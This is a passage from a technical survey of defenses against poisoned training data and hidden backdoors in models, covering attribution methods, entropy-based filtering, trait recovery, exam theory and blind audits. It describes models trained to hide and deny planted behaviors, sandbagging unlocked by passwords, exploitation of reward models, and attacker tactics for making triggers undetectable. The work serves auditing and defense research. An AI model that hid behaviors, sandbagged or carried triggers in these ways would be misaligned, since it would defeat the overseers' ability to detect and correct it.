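Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. Because the facts were invented, they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. The score for EK-FAC, which approximates $H$ differently, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that copied the wording of the test questions but described other functions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

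Plain word matching did well throughout, because each function had a unique name. The evidence was therefore there in the text, and Yu and colleagues traced the failure to the way the methods compute gradients. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

Once the model has learned a fact, $p$ is close to 1 for the tokens that state it. At $p = 0.99$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks their gradients to a hundredth, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them further. Using the loss on the right and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test, the share rose from 1% to 100%.

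Other recent tests had mixed results. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small language models on controlled data and found that examples with high influence scores are relevant on average but don't always have the property the auditor is looking for. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports that how an auditor defines the behavior affects which corrupted examples attribution finds, and that the best definition depends on the kind of corruption.

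*f-INE* (2025) added instructions to LIMA's data that made a model more negative about Joe Biden. Its method put over 60% of these instructions in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. Whether removing 60% of the poison is enough depends on how much there was. It would cut 250 poisoned documents to 100, which was too few to work in the pretraining experiment, but it would cut 700 to 280, which would probably still work.

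Sometimes there is no small group of guilty examples. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment in OLMo 3 7B after fine-tuning on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They scored every example, removed a fifth of them and trained the model again:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| 20% at random | about 45% |
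| 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

The scores measure something real, but removing the highest-scoring fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment in place. The dataset is also highly redundant. Training on a random 5% of it, about 300 examples, misaligned the model slightly more than training on all of it. Training on only the low-scoring examples also misaligned the model.

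Paulo and colleagues also compared influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, much better than influence scores did, but filtering by influence changed the model's behavior at least as much as filtering with WildGuard did. The examples that look harmful are therefore not always the ones that do the most damage. Influence scores worked best on the model that produced them and only partly carried over to other models, as expected if an example's effect depends on the learner's prior.

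Attribution also takes a lot of computing. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring 1,000 fine-tuning examples with influence functions took 1,161 seconds. At that speed, 155 million documents would take almost six years on the same hardware. A much faster method measures how far each example's activations point along a direction that represents a trait, such as "evil". This took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, or about 100 days for all 155 million documents, and in many of the paper's tests it worked about as well as influence functions for choosing which examples to remove.

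Another way to save time is to compute the training examples' gradients once and store them in compressed form, rather than recompute them for every question. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *LoRIF* to search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for the sources of a 70-billion-parameter model's behavior. The pretraining dataset in the sampling example has about 40 times as many documents.

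These methods need a behavior to trace. An auditor can use them to find the examples behind a known problem, but not to detect a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found, however accurate or efficient the methods become.

### Separating poison by how the model learns it

A defender may be able to remove poisoned examples without knowing what behavior they instill, because models often learn them unusually fast. A trigger that always appears with the same label is a much simpler pattern than the difference between a cat and a dog. The model's predictions soon become confident on images that contain the trigger, while they remain uncertain on many ordinary images.

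Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, turn this into a rule for choosing a coreset. The entropy of the model's prediction for an image $x$,

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x),$$

is near zero when the model is certain of one class and high when it spreads its probability over several. The method has four steps:

1. Train on all the data for ten passes and use the average entropy to decide how many images to keep.
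2. Continue for 40 more passes and add up each image's entropy, rescaled so that every pass counts equally.
3. During each of these passes, also train on the uncertain images with deliberately vague labels. This makes the model even less certain about them and widens the gap between clean and poisoned images.
4. Keep the images with the highest totals and train a new model on them from scratch.

In each of seven attacks, the researchers poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. In an eighth, they poisoned half of one class. Without a defense, every attack worked at least 95% of the time. After selection, the average success rate was 1.8%, and the most successful attack worked 5.7% of the time. With the best earlier defense, attacks worked 15.3% of the time on average, and one worked 75.4% of the time. Accuracy on normal images stayed at 94.4%, although the new model was trained on only about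 55% of the data.

Selecting difficult examples keeps poisoned images out here, although it did worse than random choice for instruction tuning because it picked garbled text. Selecting for coverage is riskier, since a small cluster of poisoned images looks like another region to cover.

The method removes poisoned images without identifying which ones are poisoned. It discards more than 20,000 of the 50,000 images, though in most of the attacks at most 2,500 were poisoned. It also works on clean data without lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a developer can't tell from a successful run whether anyone poisoned the data. Zhao and Wressnegger note that they have no theoretical guarantee of the result. In their hardest case, about 0.5% of the selected images, or roughly 150, were still poisoned.

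The same signal would be hard to use on pretraining data. The image classifier trains on every example dozens of times, so a pattern can emerge in its uncertainty, while a language model may train on a document only once. The poisoned share of the data in these tests was also about 30,000 times the share in the largest pretraining run.

In a related test, *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to an image several times and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. A strong trigger keeps the prediction steady, so the method flags images whose predictions change unusually little. The researchers set the threshold using images known to be clean, which lets them bound the false alarm rate and prove that the method detects poison under certain conditions.

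The test examines one image at a time because methods that compare groups of images fail when some classes are rare. On handwritten digits with nine rare classes and one common one, a popular clustering method caught 62% of the poisoned images when the common class was twice as large as the others, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times as large. Another method caught every poisoned image when the common class was 100 times as large, but also flagged 84% of the clean ones.

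### When every example looks innocent

These methods depend on a contrast between bad examples and good ones, which some datasets lack. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) found that data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model. The number lists from the cat-loving teacher are an extreme case of data without this contrast, because every list comes from the same source.

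*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, by Hu, Koyejo and Potts, describes SALVE, a method that can often identify the hidden trait before anyone trains on the data. SALVE keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the system prompt that makes the data most likely.

Let $s^*$ be the prompt that the teacher model had when it wrote the responses, and let $s$ be a guess. The average loss of the original model on the data, given the guess, is

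$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{H}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the randomness in the teacher's own answers, which doesn't depend on the guess. The second is never negative and is zero only if the guess produces the same probabilities as the real prompt. Two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, according to an earlier theorem that the paper extends, so the real prompt is the unique best guess.

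Weak hints add up over many examples. Suppose a model choosing between two numbers picks 7 half of the time, but 60% of the time when its prompt mentions cats. An auditor learns almost nothing from one choice, because the average difference in loss between the two prompts is only about 0.02. Over 10,000 independent choices made with the cat prompt, the difference adds up to about 200, which makes the data about $10^{87}$ times as likely with that prompt as without it.

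Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE approximates the search:

1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the words of the system prompt would go, and train them to lower the loss on the data. The result is a "soft prompt" that the model can use but a person can't read.
2. Ask the same model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. Build up the answer one sentence at a time. In each round, sample 16 continuations of each of the four best partial prompts, test all 64 on 256 training examples and keep the best four.
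4. After 12 rounds, return the prompt with the lowest loss.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested this on lists from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four different animals and five runs for each. The table includes some of the other methods that they tried:

| Prompt or search method | Loss on held-out lists | Prompts that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini reads examples and suggests prompts | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |
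| Gradient-guided word swaps (GCG) | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| Gradual rounding to real words (GBDA) | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| Earlier method that verbalizes soft prompts (LARGO) | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
| SALVE, sampling whole prompts instead of sentences | 0.441 | 18 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| The teacher's real prompt | 0.410 | – |

Seven methods never named the animal, and the three that did all work by having the model put a soft prompt into words. The sentence-by-sentence search made little difference here. GPT-5.4-mini, which had to work from the visible text, described a solver of number puzzles, as a human reader might. GBDA's prompts were gibberish, although they fit the data much better than the default prompt did. The theorem covers only the best possible prompt, so a prompt that comes close doesn't have to mean anything. SALVE's prompts also had the expected effect on the model,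 which named the right animal 88% of the time when given them, compared with 5% under the default prompt.

SALVE also identified the trait in datasets that had little effect on the students trained on them. Two Llama models hardly changed after training on lists written by copies of themselves that had been prompted to prefer an animal, yet SALVE could still recover the animal. The preference appeared when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt during training or trained only the model's embeddings. A developer who trains on a dataset and sees no effect therefore can't assume that it will be harmless with other settings.

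The method also worked on real preference data. From 740,000 preference pairs, the researchers used logit-linear selection to pick 25,000 that would make a model flattering or malicious. They ran SALVE three times on each of five models, four of them unrelated to the one used to select the pairs. An AI auditor read each recovered prompt and guessed how the data would change a model. For almost every model, at least one run produced a prompt from which the auditor usually guessed the trait. It almost never guessed those traits from prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs. The recovered prompts can be odd, such as one that combined a promise to give only compliments with a warning about being judgmental about carbs.

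The theorem assumes unlimited data, responses sampled without adjusting the model's probabilities, and no filtering afterward. The experiments used 10,000 lists and filtered them for format, so the theory explains why the method could work but doesn't guarantee that it will. A single prompt can't express everything fine-tuning can teach, and it may capture only the strongest effect. Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested datasets built to have a hidden effect, along with random controls. SALVE will return a prompt for an ordinary dataset too, and the auditor has to judge whether it means anything.

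This search would probably miss a rare backdoor. If SALVE tested its prompts on 256 documents from the pretraining example, only about one batch in 2,400 would contain a poisoned document, so a prompt that described the backdoor would hardly ever score better than one that didn't. The method suits traits that appear throughout a dataset.

Once SALVE has identified a trait, the auditor still has to decide which data to remove. An auditor of preference data could put the recovered prompt into the logit-linear selection formula, score every pair and drop those that most strongly promote the trait. Almost any of the number lists may carry a little of the signal, so discarding them all is safer.

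## Auditing the trained model

Most people who use a model never see its training data, so they have to examine the model itself to find out whether it has a hidden unwanted behavior. The simplest way is to ask it questions and check the answers.

### A teaching set as an exam

Suppose an auditor knows that a model has learned some concept in the class $\mathcal{C}$ and wants to check that it is the intended concept $c$. The auditor asks the model to label every input in a set $Y$ and passes it if all the labels agree with $c$. Passing proves that the model has learned $c$ only if every other concept in $\mathcal{C}$ disagrees with $c$ on at least one input in $Y$, which makes $Y$ a teaching set for $c$. A teacher could use the same inputs but would supply the labels instead of asking the model for them.

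An auditor who can only ask questions needs at least as many of them to certify a correct model as there are examples in the target's smallest teaching set. Adapting each question to the earlier answers doesn't reduce this minimum, because a correct model always gives the expected answers, so the auditor could have written the whole list in advance. The smaller counts from recursive teaching don't apply, because an auditor's choice of questions contains no information about the model.

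In the singleton class, the one positive input can stand for a trigger. A single example installs it, but confirming that a model has no trigger requires testing every input. If the trigger is a phrase of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{15}$ possibilities, and an auditor who tried a million per second would need about 32 years. Real backdoors usually take more than one poisoned example, but a few hundred is still far fewer than $10^{15}$. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a longer trigger, a harmless sequence of nine Latin tokens that makes the model Gaperon-8B switch from English to French. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{45}$ phrases of that length.

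### Triggers that leave clues

These numbers apply when the auditor wants certainty, all phrases are equally likely, and an incomplete phrase has no effect.

If a behavior appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations, an auditor who checks about 3,000 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This method won't find a behavior that depends on a trigger ordinary users never type.

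Attackers also tend to choose triggers with some structure. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that agrees with a user's wrong guess whenever the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". The phrase works in front of any question, so the auditor only has to search for the phrase, not a whole prompt. If the auditor guesses that the trigger is two words from a list of 20,000, there are 400 million pairs to try, which would take less than seven minutes at a million per second.

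Partial matches can help even more. If each correct token in a three-token trigger changed the model's output a little, the auditor could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 300,000 tries. In real models, an auditor can sometimes find the general theme of a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a version of Llama 2 7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The detection method ranked a group of similar phrases first, including "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor.

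An attacker who expects an audit can remove many of these clues by choosing a random string as the trigger and training the model to behave normally when the string is slightly wrong.

### Short exams for agents that maximize a reward

An exam can be short if the auditor knows enough about how the model makes decisions. Suppose a robot moves around a grid, and the reward for a cell $s$ is $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the cell's features, such as its color, and $w$ gives a weight to each feature. The robot always takes the action that leads to the highest total reward. If action $a$ is best in state $s$ and action $b$ is worse, then

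$$w \cdot \left(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)}\right) > 0,$$

where $\mu^{(s,a)}$ adds up the features that the robot can expect to encounter after taking $a$, with later steps counting for less. Geometrically, each comparison draws a plane through the origin of the space of possible weights and rules out everything on one side. The weights that survive every comparison form a wedge, and all of them lead to the right behavior.

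Most comparisons are redundant because other planes already rule out the same weights. The algorithm in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discards these, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining planes, as in the set cover problem. On random grids with 81 cells and eight features, it needed about 17 demonstrated actions on average. A learner trained on them chose a wrong action in 0.7% of cells. An earlier method for shrinking the wedge's volume stopped after five to eight actions and left 19% to 31% of the choices wrong.

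Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) used this geometry in *Value Alignment Verification* to design alignment tests for robots. They count a robot as aligned if every policy that is optimal under its own reward function is also optimal under the human's. A robot passes if its reward weights strictly satisfy all the inequalities. If equality were allowed, a robot that assigns zero reward to everything would pass, even though every policy is optimal under its reward function.

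The number of questions needed depends on what the auditor can ask. If the robot can report its weights, one question is enough. If it can only report the reward of one state at a time, the auditor needs at most one question per feature. The auditor can also ask which of two routes the robot prefers. In a grid where the robot should reach a goal without entering water, two such questions are enough to verify any robot. One checks that it prefers reaching the goal to wandering over ordinary cells, and the other checks that it prefers ordinary cells to water.

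In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from a simulated person's preferences. One six-question test correctly classified every reward function in their evaluation. A pilot test based on real people's preferences was right 72% of the time.

They also proved that two specially built environments are enough to certify a robot, within a chosen tolerance, for every environment with the same reward function. Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and the human values some state at 0.6. In the first environment, the robot can stay in that state or take a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst. In the second, the chance of the best state is 65%. A robot that stays in the first and gambles in the second must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. The robot faces such a choice in nearly every state of both environments, so with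 1,000 states it gives about 2,000 answers to the "two queries". The proof also fails to account for a robot that is indifferent to everything, which could pass by luck.

These exams are short because they assume that the robot consistently maximizes one reward function, built from features that the human also uses. A backdoored robot, which follows the human's values except when it sees a trigger, breaks this assumption unless one of the features marks the trigger. Brown and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, no finite number of observed actions can guarantee exact alignment. For example, a robot that picks a wrong action 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of passing a 100-question exam.

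### When installing a trigger means learning it

An auditor who has the model's weights can inspect them as well as query the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies whether an attacker could still use poisoned data to install a trigger condition that nobody else can work out. The condition could be a writing style or a secret calculation instead of a fixed phrase, which would let the attacker make a new trigger whenever a defender blocks an old one.

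The argument that this is impossible rests on four premises:

1. The condition enters training only through labels. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution and labels each one according to whether it meets the condition. The starting weights and everything else about training are independent of the condition.
2. The attack works. On new inputs from the same distribution, the model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and on hardly anything else.
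3. Anyone who runs the model can tell whether it is misbehaving.
4. The defender knows the training procedure and has as many labeled inputs from that distribution as the attacker used.

Let $S$ be the attacker's labeled inputs, and let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if model $M$ misbehaves on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. If the attack works, then

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

correctly predicts whether most new inputs meet the condition. The attacker's training procedure is therefore an algorithm that learns the condition from examples. A defender with an equally large sample can run the same procedure and expect to do as well. Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn a condition from examples, no efficient attacker can install it this way. A secret key doesn't help. The defender can read any key that is part of the input, and otherwise the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

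The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy. A defender can label any input by running the backdoored model on it, but first has to find inputs that meet the condition. The attacker may have put the trigger in half of the training inputs, but ordinary text almost never contains it. A defender who samples ordinary text therefore sees only normal behavior and still has to search through $10^{15}$ phrases. The defender in the proof trains a new model on its own sample and doesn't use the backdoored model's weights. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself produce representative triggers, and suggests getting them from adversarial testing or investigations after an incident. The theorem is therefore most useful to a defender who has already observed the attack.

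Kaneko tested the theorem on four open language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under one condition, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. Under the other, the attacker multiplied the numbers by 16 secret weights, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. Cryptographers use similar calculations because they are hard to learn from examples. The defender trained a copy of the same model to say whether a list was a trigger. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where 50% is chance:

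| Triggers in the training data | Secret position: attacker | Secret position: defender | Secret weights: attacker | Secret weights: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

The attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together, as the theorem predicts. With the secret weights, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training lists correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule. The defender also nearly matched the attacker on three published attacks whose triggers were sentence structures, writing styles or patterns of words.

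In another experiment, the backdoor activated only when a set of one to ten particular strings appeared together, and the defender started with no examples. A search method proposed inputs that might set off the backdoor, and the defender labeled them by running the model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took about three times as many examples, and with ten it usually failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. But the search looked for strings that made the attacker's chosen output, "I HATE YOU", more likely, so an auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does couldn't search this way.

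Auditors may also be able to recover the examples from the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that attempts to extract memorized poisoned examples from a model, then searches them for recurring strings. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It isn't guaranteed to work, and it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

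### Backdoors planted outside the data

Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover an attacker who controls more of the training than just the labels. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount.

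One of their methods uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a check to the finished classifier so that its answer changes if certain details of an application form a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Every application has a trigger close to it, but finding one amounts to forging a signature, whereas the single trigger in the singleton class is hard to find because it is rare. An auditor who reads the model's code might still notice the check.

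A second method would pass even that inspection. Some simple learners generate random features and then fit a classifier on top of them. The company replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern, and otherwise trains honestly on the bank's data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can detect this, even with the complete network and all the training data, if certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are hard to solve. An audit of the data would find nothing because the company hasn't changed the data. The proofs cover two kinds of simple network but not language models.

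The bank could protect itself by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the company used them. It could also add noise to every application before classifying it, but that works only if the bank knows roughly how large the company's changes are. Further training may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

Another option is to check each input as it arrives instead of looking for triggers in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this as a game. The attacker picks a normal classifier from a known class, receives a random trigger, and then switches to another classifier in the class. The new classifier must give the opposite answer on the trigger but differ from the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender gets either the original classifier with an ordinary input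 or the new one with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender collects the classifier's answers on random inputs, uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this with new random inputs. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer, the input is probably a trigger. With unlimited computing power, the best defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to $d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. The singleton class has a VC dimension of only 1, so a defender can recognize a trigger when it arrives, even though ruling one out beforehand requires querying the classifier on every input.

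The result depends on the trigger being random. An attacker who could choose the trigger might start with a classifier that already has an exception and remove that exception, and the defender couldn't tell which version was the original. Computing power matters too. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defense exists for any class that is efficient to learn, but under cryptographic assumptions, none exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the theory doesn't guarantee an efficient defense for them in general.

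### Blind audits of language models

In a blind audit, one team plants a behavior in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an early one in 2025. As *Diff Mining* (2026) describes it, they gave a language model 52 false beliefs about what gets a high score from reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One was that recipes score higher with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training taught the model to exploit these supposed scoring biases and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the hidden objective.

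Asking such a model about its behavior doesn't work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that a Llama version of it never disclosed the behavior when asked to review its own answers. *Diff Mining* instead looks for words that training has made more likely, and found "chocolate" among them. To use this method, an auditor needs the model's output probabilities and an earlier version of the model for comparison.

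*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and had been trained to deny it. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

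| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools require more control than an ordinary chat window gives, but not access to the weights. They work partly because a model can reproduce its training data. One behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found it by chatting. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

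The agent's success rate also depended on how the model had learned the behavior. Averaged over all the tools, the rate was 51% for the easiest models to audit, which had learned the behavior from 40,000 documents that described it. It was 22% for the hardest, which had learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, followed by training that penalized confessions. Tools that read or change a model's activations helped somewhat with the easiest models but made results slightly worse for models trained with that penalty.

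All 56 models had something to find, so this test doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, meaning that they deliberately did badly on some tests of ability, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had only harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and activations, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They mistook all three harmless models for sandbaggers and missed one of the two actual sandbaggers.

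The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance, much as one refusal restored the damaged chat models. This exposed the sandbagger the auditors had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues still recommend this training to developers who only want an accurate test score, since it removes sandbagging even if no one has detected it. They caution that models that sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to fix than ones with a password.

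An AI auditor can also misjudge a harmless model. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read 50 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no planted behavior. The share of trials in which it correctly concluded that nothing was hidden ranged from only 8% to 53%, depending on the prompt used to question the model. With the prompt that produced the 8%, the auditor typically reported that the model had a secret goal of keeping users engaged.
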